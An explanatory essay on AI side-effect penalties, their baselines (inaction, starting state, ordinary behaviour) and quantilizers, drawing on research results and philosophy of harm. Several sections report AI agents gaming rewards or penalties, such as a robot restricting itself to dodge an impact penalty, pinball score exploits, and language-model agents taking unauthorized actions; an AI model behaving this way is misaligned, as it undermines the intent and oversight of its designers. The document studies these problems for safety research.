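An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi game, 0.98 in the vase game and 0 in the box game, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour. The agent badly needed a penalty only in the box game. In the other two games, a penalty with the wrong baseline made a mostly well-behaved agent misbehave.

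Inaction from the start passed all three tests when the researchers ignored how long it took to reach a state and counted only decreases in reachability. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so that measure didn't penalize it and the agent had no penalty to offset.

For each penalty and game, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that performed best by a standard hidden from the agent. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The results therefore show what each penalty could achieve with the right settings, which a designer in an unfamiliar environment wouldn't know.

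Turner and colleagues tested five similar games. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. Most variants used 30 random auxiliary goals and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the game:

| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
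| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Starting state | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Inaction from the start | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Inaction for one step, without rollouts | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Inaction for one step, with rollouts | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The version without rollouts also had to learn from experience instead of planning, but it failed with the off switch in the way the calculation predicts. Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, which supports the idea that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase and decrease together.

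Each game tested a failure that researchers had already identified, so a perfect record is less impressive than it looks. None of the five contained anything like the open-door example, which Krakovna published the following year.

### Rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) tried to derive a side-effect penalty from the simpler idea that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They gave the agent an extra reward for being able to complete a future task, which was to reach a state drawn at random from all the possible goal states.

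Without a baseline, this reward encourages interference. In a minimal example with two states, the default action moves the agent permanently from the first to the second. If the agent stays in the first, it can still reach both, so it has an incentive to resist the default unless the second state is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as the first to be the future goal. With γ at 0.99, that is 100 times as likely.

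To remove this incentive, the researchers imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. Both agents then try to reach the future goal, and the reward arrives only when both have done so. In a deterministic world, if the real agent needs N steps and the imaginary one needs N′, the reward is

γ^max(N, N′)

The extra reward can never exceed γ^N′, which the real agent would get by following the baseline policy, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. If the customer would have eaten the sushi by default, the imaginary agent can never reach a goal that involves it, and the real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

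The experiments bore this out. The table gives the average number of unwanted actions per episode for agents that calculated the extra reward exactly. In the last game, the agent could collect two coins faster by pushing two boxes into places from which it couldn't retrieve them:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase in the path | Box | Two boxes and two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
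| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with a baseline of inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. The researchers then trained a neural network to estimate the extra reward, and it was less reliable. With inaction as the baseline, interference in the sushi game fell from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode with three boxes.

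### Disagreeing with a later self

Armstrong found another way these penalties can distort an agent's choices. In his example, a robot gets a reward for standing on a blue button. The penalty is based on attainable utility, and the only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button. The robot starts seven squares from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps, passes within three squares of the red one and ends seven squares from it. Each step changes how quickly the robot could reach the red button and so adds to the penalty, even though the robot isn't trying to go there.

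Armstrong then lets the robot bar itself from moving south for a while, as a free action. The last step to the red button is a move south, so the robot would have to wait for the ban to end wherever it was. Walking towards or away from the red button therefore no longer makes a difference, and the robot can go straight to the blue button without further penalty.

Suppose each button is worth 1, each turn of delay reduces its value by 10%, and the penalties simply add up. The direct route earns 0.9⁸ = 0.43, and the penalties come to 2 × (0.9³ − 0.9⁷) = 0.50. The robot loses 0.07 overall, so it would do better to stay where it is. If it first bars itself from moving south for 14 turns, it incurs a single penalty of 0.9⁷ − 0.9¹⁵ = 0.27 and gains 0.16 overall.

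Armstrong calls such an agent time-inconsistent because it would pay to restrict what its later self can do. Someone could exploit this by charging the agent for restrictions that get it nothing it wants. Oddly, the robot in the example gives up an ability it had no intention of using, since its later self would never have gone south to the red button. It does so only to change the comparison on which the penalty depends. Armstrong argues that the same thing can happen when the baseline is the starting state or inaction from the start.

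One reply was that such a penalty depends only on the current state and action, and an agent with this kind of reward normally has consistent preferences over time. The inconsistency arises because the example treats the ban as outside the robot's environment. If the state description includes the ban, the robot is technically consistent, but its penalty now depends on whether it has restricted itself, and it still has an incentive to do so because it does better that way.

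Another commenter agreed that Armstrong had found a central problem, but thought the behaviour might sometimes be desirable, because an agent that gains only the narrow ability it needs for its task may be safer than one that becomes more capable in general. That would help if the agent actually became less powerful, but in Armstrong's example the robot does exactly what an unrestricted robot with no penalty would do, and the ban only makes it look less disruptive.

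### A larger test in SafeLife

The early grids had at most a few moving objects. *SafeLife* is a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game and concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could apply them to large environments that change by themselves.

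*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested an agent that earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns in a game, but none for leaving green patterns alone. The penalty compared each action with the no-op for a single auxiliary goal. That goal came from a neural network that had learned to compress images of the game into one number, so nobody had specified that green cells mattered.

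The researchers scored side effects by comparing the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have developed without any interference. Inaction from the start was therefore the baseline for the evaluation, even though the agent trained with the one-step baseline. The table compares the penalized agent with an otherwise similar one that had no penalty:

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
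|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a static world | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove red cells in a static world | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as many |

They also tested a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In two of the static worlds, this penalty prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation did, although the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. We should expect roughly this from the starting-state baseline, which works well until something other than the agent changes the world. However, the two penalties differed in more than their baselines, because the simpler one also measured deviation differently.

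As Turner and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving. For their main comparison, they tested the agents in the same environments they had used for training, so the table doesn't show how well the agents would behave in unfamiliar ones.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Recent AI agents are often language models that can send email, edit files or use other software. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects these agents to Krakovna's work on reachability, but notes that researchers have studied the agents' side effects mostly during evaluation, not training.

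*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares an agent's actions with what the user authorized instead of with inaction. An email the user asked for therefore doesn't count against the agent, whereas a baseline of inaction would penalize it, and the task reward would have to outweigh the penalty. The benchmark gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when the trap in the task was an ambiguous request, and averaged 8.4% for the other kinds of trap.

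*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty in a setting where agents could do favours for one team that might harm another, absent team. The penalty reduced the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less. The penalty applied to a particular harm that the researchers had specified, so it didn't need a general baseline. They also tried an automatic check that showed agents the errors their earlier changes had caused. The results suggest this feedback can help agents keep granting favours while finding safer ways to do so.

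*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the closest descendant of the earlier penalties. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and compares each proposed action with a designated baseline action, such as doing nothing. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that choosing the baseline action can be difficult.

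## Whether doing nothing is neutral

In most of the games researchers have used to test side-effect penalties, the agent can stand still without endangering anyone. Altair's motionless car similarly seemed a natural baseline because it was already parked. But many real agents are in charge of something, such as a moving vehicle or a hospital patient, and for them doing nothing can be the most disruptive choice.

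### Drivers and empty roads

In an online discussion of impact measures, one participant defended inaction as the baseline with the example of a bus ride. Someone steps on your foot, and someone else steals your wallet. To see what the thief did to you, you can imagine the same ride with the thief doing nothing. Your foot still hurts, but you keep your wallet.

A critic replied that inaction gives the right answer here only because we don't usually expect a particular stranger to rob us. But on the road, one step of inaction would mean the other drivers going comatose at the wheel, which would cause crashes everywhere and leave us stuck in a huge traffic jam. Compared with that baseline, all the other drivers have an enormous effect on us just by continuing to drive.

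The defender answered that inaction should mean never leaving the garage. The critic asked when the inaction should begin. A computer game has a first move, but there is no obvious point in a person's life from which to imagine them doing nothing. Under this baseline the roads would also be permanently empty, so other drivers would always count as affecting you, because they stop you from driving at 120 miles an hour.

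Suppose your drive to work takes 30 minutes in normal traffic. It would take 20 minutes on empty roads, and 90 if every other driver passed out:

| What the other drivers do in the baseline | Your journey in the baseline | Their effect on your actual journey |
|---|---|---|
| Pass out at the wheel | 90 minutes | 60 minutes faster |
| Stay in their garages | 20 minutes | 10 minutes slower |
| Drive as you expected | 30 minutes | None |

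The first two rows are both versions of inaction, but the other drivers count as helping you under one and as getting in your way under the other.

The critic preferred the baseline in the third row, which is what people expected the agent to do. Against this baseline, ordinary driving has almost no impact, while a driver who actually passed out and caused a crash would have a large one. It also gives the right answer in the bus example, since you didn't expect anyone to take your wallet.

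The defender pointed out that what people expect is also a counterfactual, and that using it requires a lot of subjective information that may be hard to get. Sometimes people may have no definite expectation. For example, someone who is surprised by a friend's behaviour may also feel that they should have seen it coming. The critic agreed that there was no clear way to turn expectations into code, and had suggested them only to explain what people find impactful, not as a baseline for a penalty. The critic concluded that perhaps no baseline is natural.

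Even so, the example is a serious problem for a penalty that uses one-step inaction, because an AI driver would be penalized at every step for not crashing. A participant in another discussion thought the problem was the null action, not the one-step comparison, and that designers needed a more suitable policy for the imagined car to follow. Someone else wondered how such a car would behave in a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If doing nothing means holding the wheel steady, the car is penalized for swerving.

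### A pedestrian at a red light

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) gives an example in which inaction kills someone. An agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps moving at the same speed unless the agent does something. Further along the road, a pedestrian is crossing in front of a red light. If the agent now takes the null action, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian.

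Suppose the agent earns 10 points for reaching B and loses 1 point for the time spent stopping at the light, and the only penalty is 5 points for hitting the pedestrian. With the one-step baseline and simulated inaction, the agent gets this penalty as soon as it accelerates, even if it later stops, just as it did for opening the door. It therefore ends up with 5 points if it runs the red light and 4 if it stops.

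No size of penalty makes the agent drive to B and stop for the pedestrian on the way. If the penalty for hitting the pedestrian is 100, the agent gets −90 for running the light, −91 for stopping and 0 for never setting off, so it stays at A. In practice the agent would probably also be penalized for braking, because by then the pedestrian's survival is a departure from the default.

If the baseline is inaction from the start, the outcome is compared with a world where the car never left A and the pedestrian is alive. The agent then gets −90 for running the light and 9 for stopping, so it stops.

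The commenter adamShimi noted that the default in this example should not happen, whereas in other examples the default is fine. They suggested that an impact measure should judge the baseline itself, so that the agent could depart freely from a terrible default but would be penalized for departing from a good one. Vika replied that a baseline is meant to indicate what happens by default, not what should happen. Specifying what should happen usually requires collecting human judgements about each new environment, which impact measures generally try to avoid. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen.

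adamShimi still felt that there was a difference between killing someone by doing nothing and merely not killing them. Vika thought this came partly from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility. On Vika's view, an agent that does nothing is like one that nobody ever deployed. If someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the agent's impact on the world.

This seems right for an agent that is still in its box. It is much less convincing for the car, which is moving only because the agent accelerated. The agent has made the pedestrian's life depend on what it does next, and pretending that it was never there doesn't change that. If the agent has taken over someone's job, as the program at the dam had, a human would otherwise have been driving and would probably have stopped at the light.

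Armstrong also thought the example showed that a penalty must be based on some understanding of what it measures, since it is terrible for a pedestrian to die but fine for a pigeon to fly off the road. Vika disagreed, arguing that a good baseline should encourage the agent to undo any delayed effect it has set up, whether it involves a pedestrian or a pigeon. The measure of deviation can then give more weight to the pedestrian, for example because hitting a person closes off more options than startling a bird. Vika agreed that impact measures are unlikely to work without any such understanding, and suggested that agents might learn some of it from how people have arranged the world.

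### Harm by omission

Philosophers face the same problem when they define harm. According to *Counterfactual harm*, the most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it.

This account of harm works well for a punch in the face, but not for omissions. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a well-known example in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so the account implies that Batman has harmed him. By the same reasoning, you harm everyone you could have given a present to but didn't.

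If we compared every action with doing nothing, Batman would no longer count as harming Robin, because keeping the clubs is doing nothing. But no omission could then count as harm. Suppose Bob has paid a shop in advance for some golf clubs, and the clerk, Alice, doesn't hand them over. Alice has done nothing, so her conduct matches the baseline and she doesn't count as harming Bob, even though he doesn't have the clubs he paid for.

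*Counterfactual harm* avoids both results by letting the default action depend on the question. In the shop, the default is for Alice to hand over the clubs, so if having them is worth 1 to Bob, she causes a harm of 1 by keeping them. If Bob had not paid and had no other claim to the clubs, the default would be for her to keep them, and the harm would be zero. The paper gives no general method for choosing the default. It compares the choice to designing a medical trial, where it makes little sense to ask whether a drug is effective without saying whether the alternative is a placebo, another drug or no treatment.

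Even when it is clear what the agent's inaction would be, we may have to decide how other people would react to it. Suppose Bob has $2, and Alice steals $1 just before Eve would have stolen both. If Alice had done nothing, Bob would have lost both dollars, so compared with inaction she has left him $1 better off. Most people would still say that she harmed him. We can get this result by holding Eve's actual behaviour fixed. Eve didn't rob Bob, so without Alice's theft he would have $2, and the harm is $1.

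Suppose that Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, but can shoot Bob so that he dies painlessly. This case has the same causal structure as the theft. If Bob's outcomes have the same values as before (2 for surviving unharmed, 1 for dying painlessly and 0 for dying under torture), holding Eve's behaviour fixed again gives a harm of 1. But here it seems wrong to ignore what Eve would have done, since her plan was Alice's whole reason for shooting. *Counterfactual harm* therefore distinguishes harm that includes an action's effect on other people's behaviour from harm that leaves it out. The second kind resembles the courier team's rewards, where the calculation left the other couriers' behaviour unchanged.

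### A doctor who withholds a treatment

The paper also has a medical example that shows how much the default matters. Half of patients with a disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both lead to an 80% recovery rate, because the first cures 60% and half of the remaining 40% recover anyway.

Suppose a doctor gives a patient no treatment and the patient dies. If the default is no treatment, the doctor's action matches the default, so the harm is zero. If the default is the first treatment, the harm depends on how likely the patient would have been to survive with it. Since this patient dies without treatment, they would have lived only if the treatment had cured them, which has a probability of 0.6. With survival worth 1 and death worth 0, the harm is 0.6.

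We can also work out what to expect if the doctor withholds treatment from 100 patients, assuming that a treatment works equally well on patients who would have survived without it and on those who wouldn't:

| Default action | Patients harmed | Patients benefited | Harm to a patient who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First treatment | 30 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second treatment | 40 | 10 | 0.8 |

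In the last row, withholding the treatment benefits ten patients because it would have killed them and they recovered on their own.

*Counterfactual harm* uses the first default for a passing bystander with no duty of care. The bystander may have behaved reprehensibly, but failed to benefit the patient rather than harming them. It uses the second default for a doctor whose clinical guidelines required the first treatment. The doctor and the bystander may have done physically the same thing, and the patient dies in both cases, but the verdicts differ because the doctor had a duty to treat the patient.

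A side-effect penalty with inaction as its baseline would treat every agent as a bystander. This could be a mistake if a hospital gave an AI program a doctor's job. The program could let patients die without increasing its penalty, so the designer would have to rely entirely on the task reward to make it treat them.

Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute over the baseline. A program examines brain scans and recommends surgery when it finds a tumour. It is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. A human would probably have found the tumour, so the family may compare the death with what would have happened if a person had read the scan. The hospital may argue that using the program is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. It would be odd for either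 side to compare the program with nobody reading the scan, since without the program the hospital would still have had someone read it.

### A default outcome instead of a default action

Beckers and colleagues object to default actions because an agent that takes the default action can never count as doing harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The doctor has harmed the patient, although by accident. But if the default is to follow the guidelines, the harm counts as zero.

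*Counterfactual harm* would deal with this case by changing the default to no treatment, because we want to know what the drug itself did. In the earlier example, 20 of every 100 patients who receive the second treatment die of it, and 10 of those 20 would have survived without it. The harm to a patient who dies after this treatment is therefore 0.5. The answer is sensible, but only because we already suspected the standard treatment was harmful and chose a default that would reveal it.

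Beckers and colleagues instead use a default utility, a number d that represents how well off the person should be by default. An action harms someone if the outcome is worth less than d and taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

In the doctor's case, suppose the treatment would certainly have saved the patient. If the patient was entitled to expect it, d is 1, the value of survival. Death has value 0, which is below d, so the doctor has harmed the patient. If the patient had no reason to expect treatment, as with the bystander, we can set d to 0, and there is no harm because the outcome is no worse than the default. With the allergic reaction, d can be the value of a normal recovery, so the doctor counts as having harmed the patient despite following the guidelines.

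The default utility still depends on what people are entitled to expect. If Batman is a professional golfer who has bought his caddy, Robin, new clubs at the start of every season, he may harm Robin by keeping them this year. A customer who doesn't tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They regard this as an advantage, because people who disagree about whether an action was harmful can often trace their disagreement to different defaults.

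A fixed default utility can also give strange results. *Counterfactual harm* points out that someone who steals half of your lottery winnings has harmed you, even though you are still rich. If d is the value of an ordinary income, you are still well above it after the theft, so the theft doesn't count as harm. To count it, we would have to raise d to match your winnings.

The difference between the two approaches is clearest in another example from Beckers and colleagues. A self-driving car on a highway detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the collision would have. Let no injury be worth 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the other car 0.

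Bob is better off by 0.5 than if the car had done nothing. But if d is 1, Beckers and colleagues count his injury as harm. Their test for causation lets them hold some actual facts fixed, including the fact that Bob didn't hit the other car. Given that fact, he would have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence, so steering into it caused him to be hurt rather than unhurt.

They add that this wasn't *strict* harm, because doing nothing would have been worse. The manufacturer could therefore argue that the car was justified in harming Bob. Bob disagrees, claiming that he could have swerved around the obstacle in time if the car had alerted him. If we include an alert among the car's possible actions and believe Bob about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. The argument is now about which actions were open to the car and what would have followed from them, rather than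 whether to compare its action with inaction.

### Machines that do nothing

Driverless cars stopped in traffic during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Stopping may well be the most cautious choice for a single car that can't work out what to do. But a stopped car is also an obstacle, and the obstruction gets worse as more cars stop. If the baseline were that every car stops, we would have to conclude that these cars had no effect on the traffic.

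Inaction can also look like success. In a 2025 study on making benchmarks for AI agents more rigorous, Zhu and colleagues found that inactive agents could pass part of one benchmark. This could happen if, for example, 30 of 100 customer-service tasks involve a request that the company's rules forbid, and the benchmark checks only whether the customer's records are unchanged at the end. An agent that never replies would pass all 30. A working agent that passes 50 tasks would then have passed only 20 more than the inactive agent, out of a possible 70.

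Inaction is a useful baseline here because it exposes a weakness in the benchmark. A researcher who subtracts the idle agent's score from the others, or reports it beside them, will notice that some passes required no ability, and might then also check whether the agent explained to the customer why it couldn't help.

For a language model, the closest thing to a null action is often a refusal. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its AI models to behave, says that refusal is always available but has drawbacks. A model that can always refuse is never forced to do something forbidden. But suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and they aren't. If the model refuses to answer, the person may take both. Compared with a world without the model, the refusal might make no difference, or it might waste time the person could have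 spent asking a pharmacist.

### When inaction is a good baseline

The best practical argument for inaction is that it is usually easy to specify. A designer can name one output as the null action without describing good behaviour in every environment. This is why Vika's objection to using what should happen as the baseline is strong. If we could write down what should happen in every situation, we could probably put that in the agent's reward and do without the penalty.

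Designers can also make the null action safer. A lift's brakes are designed to clamp shut when the power fails, so a lift that does nothing stays where it is instead of falling. Similarly, for an agent in charge of a machine, "doing nothing" could mean handing control to a simple system that brings the machine to a safe stop.

Beckers and colleagues describe a standard like this for self-driving cars. In a complicated situation, the car alerts the driver and gives them 10 seconds to take control. If the driver doesn't respond, the car turns on its emergency lights, slows down and eventually stops. As a null action, this is far better than leaving the controls where they are. But it wouldn't have helped Bob, whose car was going to hit the obstacle in 8 seconds. A safe idle state is useful as a baseline only if the agent can reach it before something goes wrong.

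Turner suggested a more general version of this idea, in which designers train a deliberately "dumber" policy and use it as the default at each step instead of a fixed null action. The penalty would then compare what the agent does with what a simpler agent would do in the same position, such as stay in its lane and brake at red lights. This could solve the problem with the comatose drivers, but it gives up some of the simplicity that made inaction attractive. Someone has to decide how to train the simpler policy and check that it is safe.

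Inaction therefore works best as a baseline when the agent adds something optional to a situation that other people or systems already have under control. If a program that suggests improvements to a recipe stops working, the cook can still use the old recipe. Inaction works much less well as a baseline once people rely on the agent, even if it started out as an optional extra. If a hospital has replaced the staff who delivered meals with robots, nobody will bring the patients their lunch when the robots stop.

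Whether inaction is neutral also depends on how long it lasts. One of those robots can safely wait in a corridor for a minute while a bed goes past, so a minute of inaction may be a good baseline for judging how it moves around. But if the robot is still there in the evening, some patients will have gone all day without food.

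## Ordinary behaviour as the zero point

When the hospital's meal robots stop, the patients miss their usual lunch. To count the missed lunch as an effect of stopping, we could set the baseline at what a familiar or competent agent would ordinarily do in the same position. Researchers often represent ordinary behaviour as a *base distribution*, which gives each possible action a probability. For example, someone carrying lunch to a ward might take the main corridor on 60% of trips and almost never throw the tray out of a window.

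### Replacing inaction with a simpler policy

One version of this is Turner's suggestion, in the comments on Vika's post about baselines, to train a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction. Turner said that this policy would help encode what should normally happen. The penalized agent would then improve on the simpler policy without departing too far from it.

With the car approaching a pedestrian at a red light, the null action left the car rolling forward. The agent lost 5 points as soon as it accelerated, so it ended up with 5 points for running the light and 4 for stopping. If the default is instead a simple policy that brakes at red lights, accelerating carries no penalty, because that policy would still stop the car in time. The agent then gets 9 points for stopping and still gets 5 for running the light, so it stops.

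This works because the simple policy already stops at red lights. If its designers trained it on drivers who often run them, the original problem would return. A policy trained on people's behaviour reproduces whatever they do, including anything they shouldn't.

### The friend who drives to the airport

Ordinary behaviour can also be the zero point for measuring skill. Yudkowsky imagined a local friend driving him to the airport in a distant city. He can predict that they will arrive, but not which way the friend will turn at any junction. To measure the friend's optimization power, we could compare the result with what would happen if the friend chose each turn at random, with the probabilities Yudkowsky would assign.

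Suppose there are ten junctions with three equally likely choices at each, and only one of the 59,049 routes reaches the airport in time. The friend then scores about 16 bits.

Abram Demski found this baseline artificial in 2023. The visitor believes the friend knows the way, not that he is turning at random, so he thinks they will almost certainly reach the airport, whichever turns they take. Measured against these actual beliefs, the friend would score about zero. To give the friend any credit, the visitor has to forget the friend's purpose while keeping his other beliefs, such as where the streets go and how fast the car is.

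Demski suspected that any algorithm for this selective forgetting would need the agent to be detected first, so it could check how powerful a known agent was but couldn't find agents.

A commenter replied that people do this all the time without finding it strange. To judge a friend's competence, they imagine what a typical person would have done. Sometimes they don't have to forget anything. A walker who expects a forest at the top of a hill and finds a grid of suburban houses can use that expectation as the baseline. Demski agreed that such comparisons are often meaningful, but doubted that anyone could turn them into satisfying mathematics without an agent detector.

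If we only want to know how good a particular driver is, we have to decide what counts as typical, but we don't need a detector, because we already know who is driving. If 90% of local drivers would have reached the airport in time, the friend scores only 0.15 bits against them. The 16 bits measure what the friend knows that the visitor doesn't, while the 0.15 bits measure how the friend compares with other people who know the city.

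Demski's own proposal uses the observer's honest beliefs, with nothing forgotten. The visitor sees the friend as an agent heading for the airport if, after learning that the friend would turn left, the visitor would also turn left to get there. This avoids the artificial baseline, but a strong chess player wouldn't copy a beginner's moves, so they might not recognize the beginner as an agent. Demski's answer was to judge the beginner from the perspective of an observer with less time or information.

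### How quantilizers work

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers use ordinary behaviour to limit what an agent does. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives two examples of the harm these limits are meant to prevent. An AI that has to make money on the stock market may cause a crash if its utility function mentions only money. An AI that has to cure cancer might reduce cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness.

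A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random according to their original weights. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best 10% of ordinary behaviour.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to deliver hospital meals quickly, and has recorded which routes people take. The utility function scores each route by speed. If a route straddles the edge of the top fraction, the quantilizer uses only as much of its probability as it needs to fill the fraction:

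| Route | Utility | People | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 5 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stairs | 7 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 9 | 8% | 80% | 60% | 0 |
| Laboratory | 10 | 2% | 20% | 40% | 100% |

With q = 0.1, the kitchen and laboratory routes each become ten times as likely as they were for people. No route can become more than 1/q times as likely. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, and Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, then

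Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does but the utility function leaves out. If c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

If c is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, the expected harm is the probability of a disaster. Suppose people cause a disaster one time in a million and q is 0.01. The quantilizer's chance of causing one is then at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The chance reaches this limit if every disastrous action is in the top 1%.

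### When the base distribution is random output

Suppose we instead use random motor commands as the base distribution, and 5% of them cause a disaster. With q = 0.01, the bound is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The disastrous commands could make up the whole top 1%, and then the quantilizer would be certain to choose one.

Altair's objection that random output is destructive matters most here. A destructive baseline makes an idle agent look too good in a skill score, but it removes a quantilizer's protection altogether. Raising q to 0.5 would lower the bound to 10%, but the robot would choose from the better half of random movements, very few of which would deliver a meal. To have a good chance of picking a useful movement, it might need a q of one in a billion, which would allow it to make a disaster up to a billion times as likely as under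 random movement.

One critic dismissed quantilizers, arguing that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer whose strategy must fit into log₂(1/q) bits, and that restricting an AI's output in this way was already known to be unsatisfactory. But the argument assumed that the base distribution gave equal weight to all strategies of a given length. A commenter replied with an example in which people manage a task about half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 needs only 2 bits of selection to do better than them, because it starts from attempts that are already fairly good.

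The base distribution can also keep the agent from handing its job to something more dangerous. An agent that only has to achieve a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if building a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution.

### What the utility function leaves out

A smaller q makes the agent more effective at what the designer wrote down, but increases the risk from anything the designer forgot. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes q as a setting that people can adjust to suit their tolerance for risk. In the hospital example, suppose that walking through the laboratory spoils an experiment, which the utility function doesn't mention. The best setting depends on how much the experiment is worth:

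| Rule | Average utility as written | After subtracting a hidden loss of 10 | After subtracting a hidden loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate people | 6.02 | 5.82 | 4.02 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.1 | 9.2 | 7.2 | −10.8 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.05 | 9.4 | 5.4 | −30.6 |
| Maximize | 10 | 0 | −90 |

If the experiment is worth 10, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 does best. If it is worth 100, the robot should imitate people.

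Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizing offers the best guarantee. Suppose the effects that the utility function leaves out are never good and do at most k harm on average. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least its average utility under that function, minus k/q. If q is chosen well, no other strategy has a higher guaranteed minimum.

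The guarantee is weaker if the hidden effects can also be good. Suppose that people who take the main corridor often notice patients in trouble, which is worth 100 per trip, while each trip through the laboratory does 3,000 worth of damage. For people, these effects cancel out on average, since 0.6 × 100 = 0.02 × 3,000. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 never uses the main corridor, and the damage it does in the laboratory averages 600 over all its trips. If there is a limit to how good a hidden effect can be, quantilizing still has the best guaranteed minimum, but that minimum is lower. If hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation has a guaranteed minimum.

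*When to use quantilization* considers this the right way to model a fully general, autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have complicated effects far into the future. Quantilizers would then suit only narrower tasks where performing somewhat better than people is enough and rare, unnoticed benefits don't matter much. The post leaves open whether any important tasks are like this.

It also explains why a quantilizer has to pick at random. If a designer instead gave the agent a bonus for resembling people and let it choose the action with the highest total score, it would usually settle on a single action. Suppose people spread their choices evenly over 100,000 slightly different movements. An agent that always makes the same one is 100,000 times as likely to make it as they are. If all the hidden harm comes from that movement, the agent's expected harm is 100,000 times theirs.

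Carey tested quantilizers in three games, each with a flawed reward. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. An agent trained to maximize this reward stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and the maximizer fell over. In the third, a pinball program trapped the ball between two bumpers to score points indefinitely, which Carey assumed the designer did not want.

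The quantilizers imitated only the human games that earned the most reward. They outperformed the maximizers in all three games, but their results against plain imitation were mixed. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation in the hopping robot game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, one of the games where they did worse, so these results are weak evidence that the guarantee predicts where quantilizing will help. The programs also learned from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

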